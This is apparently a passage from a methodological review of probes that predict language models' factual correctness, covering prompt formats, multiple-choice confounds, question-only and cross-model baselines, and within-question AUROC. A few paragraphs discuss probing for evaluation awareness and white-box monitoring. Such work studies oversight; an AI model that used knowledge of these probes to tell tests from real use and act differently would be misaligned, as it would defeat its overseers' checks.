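| Few-shot examples | The same colon, after solved examples | A short answer in the style of the examples |
| Chat template | A marker that opens the model's turn | Hard to predict if pretraining rarely included the markers |
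| Multiple choice | "Answer: (" after a list of options | Usually a letter, more reliably after examples |
| True-or-false statement | The statement's full stop | Nothing is needed, because the probe reads the statement |

A bare question gives a base model the least guidance, so the model may continue with a second question instead of an answer, which the marking rule counts as an error. A pre-answer probe can then get a higher AUROC by predicting whether the model will answer at all. Adding "A:" after the question makes an answer more likely, but the model may keep writing after it, which makes the output harder to mark. Wording can also change the answers themselves. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, a 2023 paper, found that accuracy on the same facts differed depending on whether models completed a sentence, answered a question or checked a statement.

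Solved examples show a base model the task and how long the answer should be. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) used them with the base version of Gemma 3 27B in a contest to fill in missing facts. To get the area of a lake, they gave the model five completed sentences about other places, followed by an unfinished one about the lake. They took one example from each fifth of the range of areas, so that the examples would not push the model towards large or small numbers. When a question might have no answer, about a third of the examples had "none" as the answer.

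If the same examples precede every question, part of their effect on the activation is the same for every question. That part can't change the AUROC, because adding a fixed vector *c* to every activation *h* changes each score from *w* · *h* + *b* to *w* · *h* + *w* · *c* + *b*, which keeps the scores in the same order. Using different examples for each question adds a different vector each time, which acts as noise.

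A chat template surrounds the question with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. A base model may have seen few or none of these tokens in pretraining, and one of them is often the last token of the prompt, where the pre-answer probe reads. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) uses the raw prompt for the main results of its base model, which has no chat interface yet, and reports both settings in an appendix. It also mentions that the chat markers in a smaller base model have nonzero embeddings. Experimenters should check the markers' embeddings before using a template on a base model.

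Tuned models can also be tested without the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions each, keeping the content the same with and without the template, and the template lowered accuracy in all six. *LLM DNA* (2025), which detects whether two models are related from the text they produce, was 1–3% more accurate without the template. It argues that plain prompts compare tuned and base models more fairly, though the same plain text may still be more familiar to one model than the other.

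### Separating the prompt from the training

Many comparisons give the base model a completion prompt and the tuned model a chat prompt, so a difference in their results could come from the prompt or from the training. Khalil and Mourad also gave the tuned models the completion prompt. They asked for 100 areas, accepted answers within 5% of the true value, and took the most common answer from 8 to 12 samples. The table shows each model's accuracy with its best wording.

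| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The first two columns, which differ in the model but not the type of prompt, are 5 to 40 points apart. The last two, which differ only in the prompt, are at most 5 points apart. For the two Gemma 3 models, this strongly supports the paper's claim that the loss comes from the tuned weights. For the other two models, the gaps of 8 and 5 points between the first two columns could be chance, because their standard error is about 7 points if we ignore that both columns use the same questions.

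The tuned Gemma 3 27B also produced the right area at least once for only 69% of the questions, compared with 95% for the base model. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the model lost facts during tuning. Another possible reason is that the tuned model's samples vary less, so they are less likely to include the right number.

The experiment didn't test a base model with a chat template, so it doesn't show how the template affects base models. The final contest scores were 0.684 for the base Gemma with a completion prompt and 0.568 for the tuned one with a chat prompt. Because both the model and the prompt format changed, the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

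Changing the prompt format changes the labels in a probing study. With accuracies of 0.88 and 0.58, the base and tuned Gemma 3 27B must have different labels on at least 30 of the 100 questions. Labels can also differ widely when accuracies are similar. The tuned model scored 0.59 with chat and 0.58 with completion, but as few as 1 or as many as 83 labels could have changed between the two.

### Multiple choice

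Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can get them right by chance. If a model picks an option at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, even a probe that perfectly separates known answers from guesses cannot distinguish lucky guesses, which are marked correct, from unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is then 1 − *g*/2, where *g* is the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses.

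| Questions the model knows | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With open-ended questions, where guesses are almost never right, the limit on the score would be close to 1 in every row. Multiple choice therefore lowers the score most for models that know little, and a small base model can look worse at separating its right and wrong answers just because it guesses more often.

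A model's preference for one letter can raise a probe's AUROC. Suppose a model has learned half the answers and writes "A" for the other questions, on a test where each letter is correct equally often. All its answers of "B", "C" and "D" are right, but only 40% of its "A" answers are. A probe that detects only whether the next letter is "A" then has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the correct letters are already evenly spread. Computing the AUROC only over pairs of answers with the same letter would lower this probe's score to 0.5.

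A probe can predict which letter a model will choose before it answers. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes at the last prompt token of six instruction-tuned models, using questions with two or four options. Probes for the option the model was about to choose had AUROCs of 0.995 to 1.00.

When questions had two options, probes trained to predict the correct one had an average AUROC of 0.894 on TruthfulQA and 0.992 on the science questions of SciQ. These scores do not measure whether a model's activations separate its own right answers from its wrong ones. If a model picks the right option 90% of the time, whichever option that is, a probe that detects only the model's choice would have an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting the correct option.

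The choice of an option and the choice of a letter also appear at different places in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with four-option school science questions. At the line break after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers. In the text "Answer: (", a probe could identify it only from later layers.

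Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters without moving the options, so that the correct text might now be labeled "C" instead of "A", and tested the same probes again. In the middle layers at the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. In the late layers near the answer, they identified the letter but no longer the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option by its content and then bind it to a letter.

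In a multiple-choice prompt, the answer letter becomes readable from the activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the usual pre-answer position. A score measured there may partly reflect the model's preference for certain letters or errors in matching letters to answers. Neither problem arises when a model writes out an answer such as "dry ice". Both models in the experiment were trained further after pretraining, so a base model may match letters to answers less reliably.

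### True-or-false statements

A statement such as "Dry ice is solid CO2" can be labeled true or false without the model generating an answer. Because this label is fixed in advance, rewording the statement without changing its meaning can change the AUROC only by changing the activations.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including the base version of OLMo 7B, on statements they had altered with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the altered text became less probable to the model. They found this decline in every model family and dataset they tested. They trained and tested new probes on each altered set, so the decline can't come from a probe fitted to different wording.

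They conclude that models have fragile representations of knowledge. Some of the changes may also destroy information, because a typo can turn one name into another and a machine translation can be wrong. The usual trivia formats leave the names intact, so they probably cause smaller losses. *Inside-Out* (2025) supports this for a candidate-answer probe, which performed about equally well in early experiments whether the prompt asked the model to answer the question or to check an answer.

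### Using a probe under another prompt

Fitting a new probe for each prompt format shows whether correct and incorrect answers are still linearly separable in the activations. Reusing a probe fitted on another format is a stricter test, because the answers must also separate along the same direction.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, ran the stricter test on Gemma 2 2B. They used unfinished sentences about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and read the activations at the last token. A fact counted as "known" if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse was true. They trained probes on the plain sentences and tested them on altered ones. Before the training split, there were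 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten plain sentences.

| Change to the test prompt | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0.820 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.882 | 0.802 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 0.877 | 0.797 |
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.871 | 0.791 |
| The same fact asked as a question in front | 0.856 | 0.756 |
| Solved examples about different names | 0.845 | 0.753 |
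| Solved examples about the same name | 0.771 | 0.650 |

Small edits to the prompt lower AUROC by 1 to 3 points, and adding solved examples lowers it by 5 to 13. Accuracy falls further than AUROC in every row. A shift common to all the activations would cause this, because it moves scores across the threshold without changing their order. The larger drops in AUROC require the activations to change differently for different questions. Solved examples about the same name as the question could have this effect, because they have to be different for each name.

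The labels make these results harder to apply to trivia. An answer in 400th place counts as known, and the labels exclude the unclear cases in the middle, so the two classes are further apart than correct and incorrect answers would be. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether Tamoyan and colleagues recomputed the labels for each altered prompt. If they kept the old labels, part of the loss could come from examples that changed which facts the model recalled.

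Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reaches a much more negative conclusion from work on whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, known as evaluation awareness. Noël placed identical tasks inside six wordings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, giving 36 pairs of wordings. For each pair, the direction was the mean activation under the test wording minus the mean under the ordinary one. Across ten instruction-tuned models, two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

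A rotation of that size would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.62 if the noise in the activations were normal and equally large in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the cosine alone isn't enough to calculate the loss in AUROC.

Noël's classes differ only in their wording, so rewording the prompts replaces the contrast that defines the direction. The known and forgotten facts in the study by Tamoyan and colleagues share one wording, as correct and incorrect cases do in an ordinary trivia probe, so their result is the better guide to how a trivia probe will handle small changes to the prompt's wording. Neither study tests a correctness probe when the format changes from completion to a chat template or multiple choice.

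A larger change of task can greatly reduce a probe's AUROC, even when both classes use the same wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the probe directions for the two formats were almost at right angles. Probes fitted on bare statements lost much of their AUROC on the questions at some layers but little at others. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave similar results, so the last token does not explain them.

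Adding an instruction changed the probe's direction much more than rewording one did. Probes from differently worded instructions, such as asking whether a statement was correct or whether it was true or false, had closely aligned directions. These models were all tuned to follow instructions, so the effect could be smaller in a base model.

A probe can also keep working when the activations change a great deal. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify which step of a maths solution Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had reached. They trained the probes on solutions in a fixed layout and tested them on solutions generated without a prescribed layout. The average cosine similarity between activations from the two sets was only 0.41, yet the probes were 83% to 93% accurate at their best layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%. Step-number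 probes may transfer more easily than correctness probes, but the experiment shows that measuring how similar the activations are can't replace testing the probe on the new format.

### When a probe detects the format

A probe can also score well by detecting the prompt's format instead of the property it is meant to measure. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from people's opening messages to a chatbot. After another model rewrote the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as benchmark questions. Rewriting them in an academic tone, without the structure, had almost no effect.

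Devbunova then trained a probe on four groups of prompts, so that tests and ordinary messages each appeared in both structured and conversational form. The error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. The training data included other prompts from the same four sources, so the probe might have learned to recognise the sources. The experiment is strong evidence that the original probe relied on format, but weaker evidence that the new one detects a prompt's purpose.

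The same thing can happen when a trivia study combines formats. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in each of two formats, with 70% accuracy in one and 40% in the other. A probe that detects only the format then has an AUROC of 0.65 on the combined answers. Computing the AUROC separately for each format removes the advantage of detecting the format. All versions of a question also belong in the same fold, as do repeated samples of its answer.

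### Reporting several templates

Measuring how much AUROC depends on the prompt template requires testing more than one template. If AUROC varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.03, averaging over four independently chosen templates halves the error due to template choice, to 0.015. Adding questions reduces only the error due to question choice.

Comparisons between models suffer most when different templates favour different models. Noël measures this with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in the models' scores that comes from stable differences between them. For *k* prompts and *n* sets of test items,

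reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × prompt)/*k* + *V*(model × items)/*n* + *V*(rest)/(*kn*)]

where *V* is a variance and "model × prompt" covers differences in how each prompt affects each model. For four Qwen2.5 models, the reliability was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. About nine wordings would reach the conventional target of 0.80 if the models really differed as much as published scores suggest.

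Those figures come from four models and a different task, so nine is not a rule for trivia probes. An experimenter can estimate the same variances for trivia by testing several models with several templates. For two models, it is enough to check whether the difference in AUROC has the same sign under every template.

Activations can also be averaged over prompts before fitting the probe, but there is little evidence that this helps. Mishra and colleagues predicted whether irrelevant details would lower a model's confidence in its answer, and got an AUROC of 0.760 after averaging over four versions of each problem and 0.747 with one version. With 135 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, which is larger than the difference between them. Averaging would also hide the variation between templates that a comparison is meant to show.

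A useful report gives the AUROC and the model's accuracy for every template, along with the mean and range. The experimenter should choose the templates before seeing the results, since reporting the best of several inflates the score, just as choosing the best layer does. The exact text also matters, including spaces and line breaks. Noël implemented one published method in 12 ways, varying details such as line breaks, the tokens included and the layers searched. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores.

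Transfer between prompt templates needs its own table, with a row for each training template and a column for each test template. Labels always come from the test template. The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out scores. The gap between any other entry and the diagonal entry in its column shows how much lower a probe trained on a different template scores than one trained on the test template, using the same test activations and labels.

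## How much comes from the question rather than the model

Some trivia questions are hard for almost every language model. A probe that detects them can predict many of a model's errors without any information about that model.

A probe can get a high score by detecting only which questions are hard. In the earlier example, a model was right 80% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. If all models have these accuracies on the same halves, a probe that only separates the two halves has an AUROC of 0.80 on each model.

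Real questions are less clear-cut, because difficulty depends partly on the model. A model may answer science questions well and history questions poorly, and anyone who has seen its past results could predict many of its errors from the topic alone. It may also lack a single fact in a subject where it usually does well, which nobody could predict from the text of the question. The claim that a model "knows what it knows" is strongest if its activations can be used to predict these isolated gaps. Researchers have tested this by comparing the activations with other sources of information about the question, and by comparing different answers to the same question.

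### Question-only baselines

A question-only baseline predicts whether the model will be right from the question's text. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built one from sBERT, a network of 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers the questions, and a marking rule labels each answer.
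2. A classifier learns to predict those labels from the sBERT vectors of the questions.
3. A second classifier learns to predict the same labels from Llama's own activations.
4. The first classifier's held-out score is subtracted from the second's.

The score from step 2 is the *Approximate Question-side Effect*, or AQE, so the calculation is

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from activations − AQE

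Seo and colleagues assume that sBERT can represent simple properties of a question, such as its topic, but is too small to have stored many facts. If so, its predictions should come from the question alone.

Across six datasets, which did not include TriviaQA, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. It was highest on ParaRel, a set of facts built from a fixed list of relations, where Llama's accuracy varied greatly between domains. A three-layer neural probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89 on ParaRel, so a classifier that never used those activations could achieve most of the probe's score.

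Seo and colleagues also identify features of datasets that help such a classifier. A model that guesses on two-option questions is right half the time, so the classifier can predict a higher success rate just by recognising the format. Incomplete answer keys also help. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong.

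To reduce the effect of topic, they split ParaRel again so that no domain appeared in both the training and test sets. Both scores fell, but the difference between them doubled. The last column of the table shows a separate calculation, explained below.

| ParaRel split | Probe on activations | sBERT baseline | Difference | Model-side signal alone, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
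| No shared domains | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that probes make more use of model-side information when the question reveals less. The difference between two AUROCs can't support that conclusion, because AUROCs aren't additive. For example, two independent signals that each have an AUROC of 0.76 and are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes reach 0.84 together. Adding the second signal raises the AUROC by only 0.08, although that signal alone is 0.26 above chance.

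For independent signals of this kind, a different quantity does add up. Let *z* be the point on the standard normal curve with a share of the area equal to the AUROC to its left. Then

*z*²(both signals) = *z*²(question) + *z*²(model)

Applying this to ParaRel gives the last column of the table. On this scale, the model-side signal becomes weaker after the split, but with subtraction it becomes stronger. The independence assumption is doubtful because a model is likely to lack facts that are obscure in general, so 0.78 and 0.69 aren't reliable estimates. But they show that even the direction of the change depends on how one separates the two signals.

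The paper describes the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. A full Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In the example with two equal signals, the second one adds 0.08 if it comes last and 0.26 if it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.17. The subtraction always adds the model-side signal last, so it credits the question with everything the two signals share. Nobody can compute the other order from these data, because the activations can't be stripped of information about the question.

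Subtraction is still a valid way to measure gain over a named baseline. The statement "the activations add 0.06 to sBERT on ParaRel" compares two predictors, and the paired bootstrap can put an interval around the difference. The calculation doesn't justify calling the 0.06 the model's amount of self-awareness.

That gain also depends on the baseline. A small text model may represent a question's topic but not how obscure a particular name is, so some information from the question would be wrongly credited to the model being tested. Larger embedding models, such as the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used for their text baseline, reduce this problem but have stored more facts of their own. Ashuach and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, and on factual questions the tested model's activations had only a small advantage over it.

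They also tested how much of the signal comes from the named entities and nouns in a question. They put only these words into a sentence of the form "This text discusses..." and ran it through the model. Probes on the resulting activations still predicted whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On TriviaQA, these probes had an AUROC 75% as far above 0.5 as the original probe's, so an AUROC of 0.76 would fall to about 0.70.

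Most of the signal therefore comes from the names, but it may still depend on the model being tested. That model's activations may reflect whether it has learned anything about those names. Repeating the test with another model's activations would help separate what the tested model has learned about a name from how obscure the name is in general.

### Probes on another model's activations

A cross-model probe predicts one model's correctness from another model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues compared such probes with *self-probes*, which use the model's own activations. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and each served both as the target, whose correctness was predicted, and as a source of activations. The probes read activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and the main results average the AUROC over those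 layers.

The cross-model probe has access to everything in the question that a capable language model can represent, so it is a stronger baseline than sBERT. If the self-probe still does better, the target's activations probably contain information specific to the target.

On the full factual test sets, self-probes had no clear advantage for two of the three models. Gemma was the exception, but its activations were also the best external source in seven of the nine factual comparisons, so they seem to predict correctness well whichever model is answering. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a fourth model, the self-probe's advantage on TriviaQA ranged from −0.010 to +0.018, and only Gemma's was statistically significant.

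#### Why agreement hides an advantage

The three models' answers matched in correctness on about 80% of factual questions. Two unrelated models that each answer half the questions correctly would match on 50%.

A cross-model probe benefits when the two models tend to get the same questions right, even if the source model's activations contain no information specific to the target model. Suppose models A and B each get half the questions right, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Knowing exactly which questions B got right would be enough to predict A's results with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe on B's activations can benefit in the same way, by detecting whether B is right and predicting the same result for A.

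Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model, source or target, answered correctly and the other answered incorrectly. On TriviaQA, this left 1,588 to 2,320 of 10,000 questions for each pair of models. They did not retrain the probes on these subsets, because a probe could then learn to detect whether the source was correct and predict the opposite for the target.

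Self-probes won in all nine factual comparisons, formed by three models and three datasets. The paper gives the advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

share closed = (self AUROC − cross-model AUROC) / (1 − cross-model AUROC)

Seven of the nine advantages remained significant when Qwen-3-32B was included as a possible source. The next table shows the TriviaQA results for all four targets. The last two columns are calculated from the published advantage and share, which are both rounded, so the values are approximate.

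| Target model | Advantage in AUROC | Share closed | Self-probe AUROC | Best cross-model AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.034 | 6.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 3.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.022 | 4.1% | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The self-probes have an advantage, but even they are close to chance on these questions. These scores are averaged over layers, including early ones where little is readable. Scores are somewhat higher at the best layer, where the self-probes reach roughly 0.53 to 0.61 and lead by 0.012 to 0.081. Even so, a probe that scores about 0.75 on all of TriviaQA loses most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers once the questions on which models agree are removed.

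The advantage is near zero in the early layers, becomes consistently positive from about layer 10 to 15 (25% to 40% of the way through these models), and grows towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues link this to models retrieving facts from memory in the middle layers. On this account, the early layers mostly represent the text, which is the same for every model.

#### Why the cross-model probe can fall below chance

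A cross-model score of 0.46 is below the 0.50 expected from a probe with no useful information, and the way the researchers selected the questions can explain why. If B's activations contain a weak signal of B's own success, that signal also predicts A's success on the full training set, so the probe gives it a positive weight. But on the questions where A and B differ, B's success always means A's failure, so the same signal ranks answers in the wrong order.

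An advantage for one target model is evidence that at least one of the two models has private information, but not necessarily the target. For example, if A's activations contain no private information, a self-probe on A might score 0.50 on the disagreements. If B's private signal lowers the cross-model probe's score to 0.46, A still appears to have an advantage of 0.04.

The full pattern is harder to explain this way. All three original models had an advantage as targets, even though each was compared with the better of two other sources. A private signal in only one model would not easily produce that result. The results on the MATH dataset also show that the selection does not create an advantage by itself. With more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of the original models, self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 lower than the best cross-model probe.

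Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that the questions the models disagree on are harder and produce different-looking activations. They reply that this should weaken self-probes and cross-model probes equally, whereas the cross-model probes weakened more. But the reversed signal would also weaken cross-model probes more, so their reply does not rule out the reversed signal.

A more direct test would keep all the questions. The experimenter would train two probes to predict A's correctness, one on B's activations and the other on A's and B's together, and measure the gain with a paired bootstrap. Both probes would need careful regularisation because the second has more inputs. If the second probe predicted better, that would mean A's activations add information to B's, and the size of the gain would apply to ordinary trivia questions.

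### Predictors trained on many models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against private knowledge in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained language models to predict whether an answer would be correct, using records of questions, responses and whether each response was marked correct. The training adjusted the predictor's weights through a small set of added parameters, so the predictors are not probes on a frozen model.

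Their first experiment asked whether a model predicts its own results better than another model does. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict both models' success on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, from the question alone. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

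Qwen predicts its own results with an AUROC 0.031 higher than Llama does, but Llama predicts its own results with an AUROC 0.006 lower than Qwen does. Averaging these differences (+0.031 and −0.006) cancels any general superiority of one predictor and leaves a self-advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With about 3,500 test questions, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01, so these advantages could be due to chance. They also don't rule out the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found.

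When the predictor is shown the response, its task becomes partly one of marking that response. Qwen then predicted Llama's results with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama predicted its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers more MMLU questions correctly and can more often recognise a wrong answer. A stronger model can mark a response better than the model that made the mistake, whether or not the weaker model has private information.

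Training might also have erased a private signal, so a further test used five models as predictors without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, including itself. General ability again mattered more than whether a model was predicting its own answers.

They then trained one *generalized correctness model*, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its prompt included the name of the model that had produced each response. On TriviaQA it reached a mean AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for predictors each trained on a single model's records, and it did better for all eight models. It also transferred to Phi-3-mini, whose records were not in its training data. On MMLU, its AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own records.

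Model names contributed little to the predictor's performance. When the only other inputs were the question and the option chosen, training without the names lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. A predictor trained on a single model's records scored 0.810 under the same conditions. Most of what the general predictor had learned therefore applied to all the models.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that transfers between models and does not depend on introspection. Their results are good evidence that patterns shared across models can predict most of what these methods predict, but weaker evidence that a model has no private information about its own correctness, because most of the comparisons leave out the target model's activations. Both the general and the single-model predictors started from Qwen3-8B, whichever model had written the answers. The general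 predictor trained on eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor, so the comparison between 0.901 and 0.869 measures the value of more training examples.

The self-prediction tests also have the weakness that Ashuach and colleagues describe, because they use full test sets, on which models largely agree. MMLU includes mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found no private signal even on questions where models disagreed. Both sets of results are consistent with models sharing most of the predictable pattern in their errors, and with factual recall adding a small part that is specific to each model.

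A trivia probe's score can't be compared directly with the 0.901, because the general predictor takes the model's response as input and can check it against its own knowledge. A fair comparison for a pre-answer probe would use a predictor given only the question and trained on the results of many models, including the target.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The most complete way to remove the effect of question difficulty is to compare only answers to the same question. *Within-question AUROC* pairs the model's correct answers to a question with its incorrect answers to that question, so recognising a hard question can't raise the score.

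An ordinary AUROC on sampled answers includes pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, but they are too rare to affect it much. If a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each and gets five right on each question, only 25,000 of the 25 million correct-incorrect pairs (0.1%) come from the same question.

| Pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
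| From the same question | 1,000 × 5 × 5 | 25,000 |
| From any questions | 5,000 × 5,000 | 25,000,000 |

Only one in a thousand pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer comes from the same question. Improving a probe from random to perfect ranking within every question would therefore raise the overall AUROC by only 0.0005 if nothing else changed. The share of same-question pairs depends on the number of questions. Sampling more answers per question doesn't change it, because same-question pairs and total pairs grow at the same rate.

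Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, report both measures for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. A logistic probe read the last token before the final answer, after the reasoning. These are the results, with the share of a question's ten samples that gave the same answer as a rival score:

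| Model | Overall AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |

For Qwen, only 266 of the 1,000 questions had both correct and incorrect samples. Each of these questions supplies at most 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so at most 6,650 of the nearly 20 million pairs in the overall AUROC compare answers to the same question. An overall score of 0.948 is therefore compatible with almost any ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

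The within-question score of 0.743 (95% interval 0.707 to 0.779) is still well above chance. Question difficulty can't explain it, but how often the model gives each answer might. A model that is fairly sure of an answer tends to repeat it, and counting the repeats requires no activations. The probe does slightly better than that count for Qwen and worse for Ministral. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose among a question's answers, accuracy was about the same as with a majority vote.

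The drop from 0.948 to 0.743 exaggerates the role of difficulty, because the two scores also come from different sets of questions. The within-question score excludes the 734 questions that Qwen always got right or always got wrong, which are probably the easiest to tell apart. Computing the overall AUROC on only the remaining 266 questions would show how much of the drop comes from this exclusion. The exclusion also removes the mistakes that Qwen made consistently. In a multiple-choice experiment in the same paper, the probe gave an average score of 0.67 to wrong answers that the model repeated under every order of the options.

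Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. That information could still be private to the model. For example, its activations might indicate that it lacks a fact most similar models have, which would raise the overall AUROC without affecting the within-question AUROC. Holding the question fixed removes this signal along with general question difficulty, so a low within-question AUROC doesn't show that the overall AUROC comes from difficulty.

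The measure is uninformative for a probe applied before the answer, because such a probe gives every answer to the same question the same value and so always scores exactly 0.5. Xi and colleagues could get a higher score before the final answer only because the reasoning that precedes it differs between samples.

A report should also specify how it combines results across questions. A question with five correct and five incorrect samples has 25 correct-incorrect pairs, while one with nine correct and one incorrect has nine. Pooling all the pairs gives the first question more weight, while averaging the AUROCs of individual questions weights them equally.

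#### A larger set of answers to each question

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge with nearly the same measure. For each question, it takes the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher, then averages over questions. The only difference is that ties count as zero instead of half. The definition works with any method of scoring answers, so the researchers could compare a probe with scores based on the model's output probabilities.

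The researchers used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each gave 1,000 randomly sampled answers and one greedy answer to every question. A language model marked the answers. The reference answer was missing from the sample for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

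A linear probe on the activations ranked the answers better than all three of the output-based scores it was compared with, including P(True). The average improvement was 40% in relative terms, as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is unlikely to be luck if the wrong answers were varied, because with 100 different wrong answers, a random order would put the correct one first for about 1% of questions. But these correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the model, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in wording.

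These results look more favourable to probes than those of Xi and colleagues, who found that activations worked about as well as counting repeated answers. Several differences could explain this. The probe in *Inside-Out* uses a representation of the question and answer together, while Xi and colleagues' probe uses the token just before the final answer. The models, the facts and the scores the probes were compared with also differ. In both studies, activations can separate right from wrong answers when difficulty is constant, but the results differ on whether simpler signals do equally well.

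Even when comparing answers to the same question, the signal may not be specific to one model. An answer can be implausible to any reader, such as a novelist who died before the book was published, so another model's activations might rank the same answers just as well. Scoring one model's answers with a second model's activations, question by question, would test this.

### What each test can establish

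| Comparison | What a clear advantage establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations against a question-only baseline | The activations predict correctness better than that representation of the text | Whether a stronger text model would close the gap |
| Self-probe against cross-model probe, all questions | The target's activations predict its results better than the other model's do | Whether they are private or just more informative in general |
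| The same comparison, disagreements only | At least one of the two models has information about its own success | Which model has it, and how much it matters on ordinary questions |
| Predictor trained on many models against one trained on a single model | Models share patterns of success and failure | Whether the target's activations would add anything |
| Within-question AUROC against 0.5 | The signal separates answers as well as questions | Whether it is private, and whether the model can tell which questions it knows |

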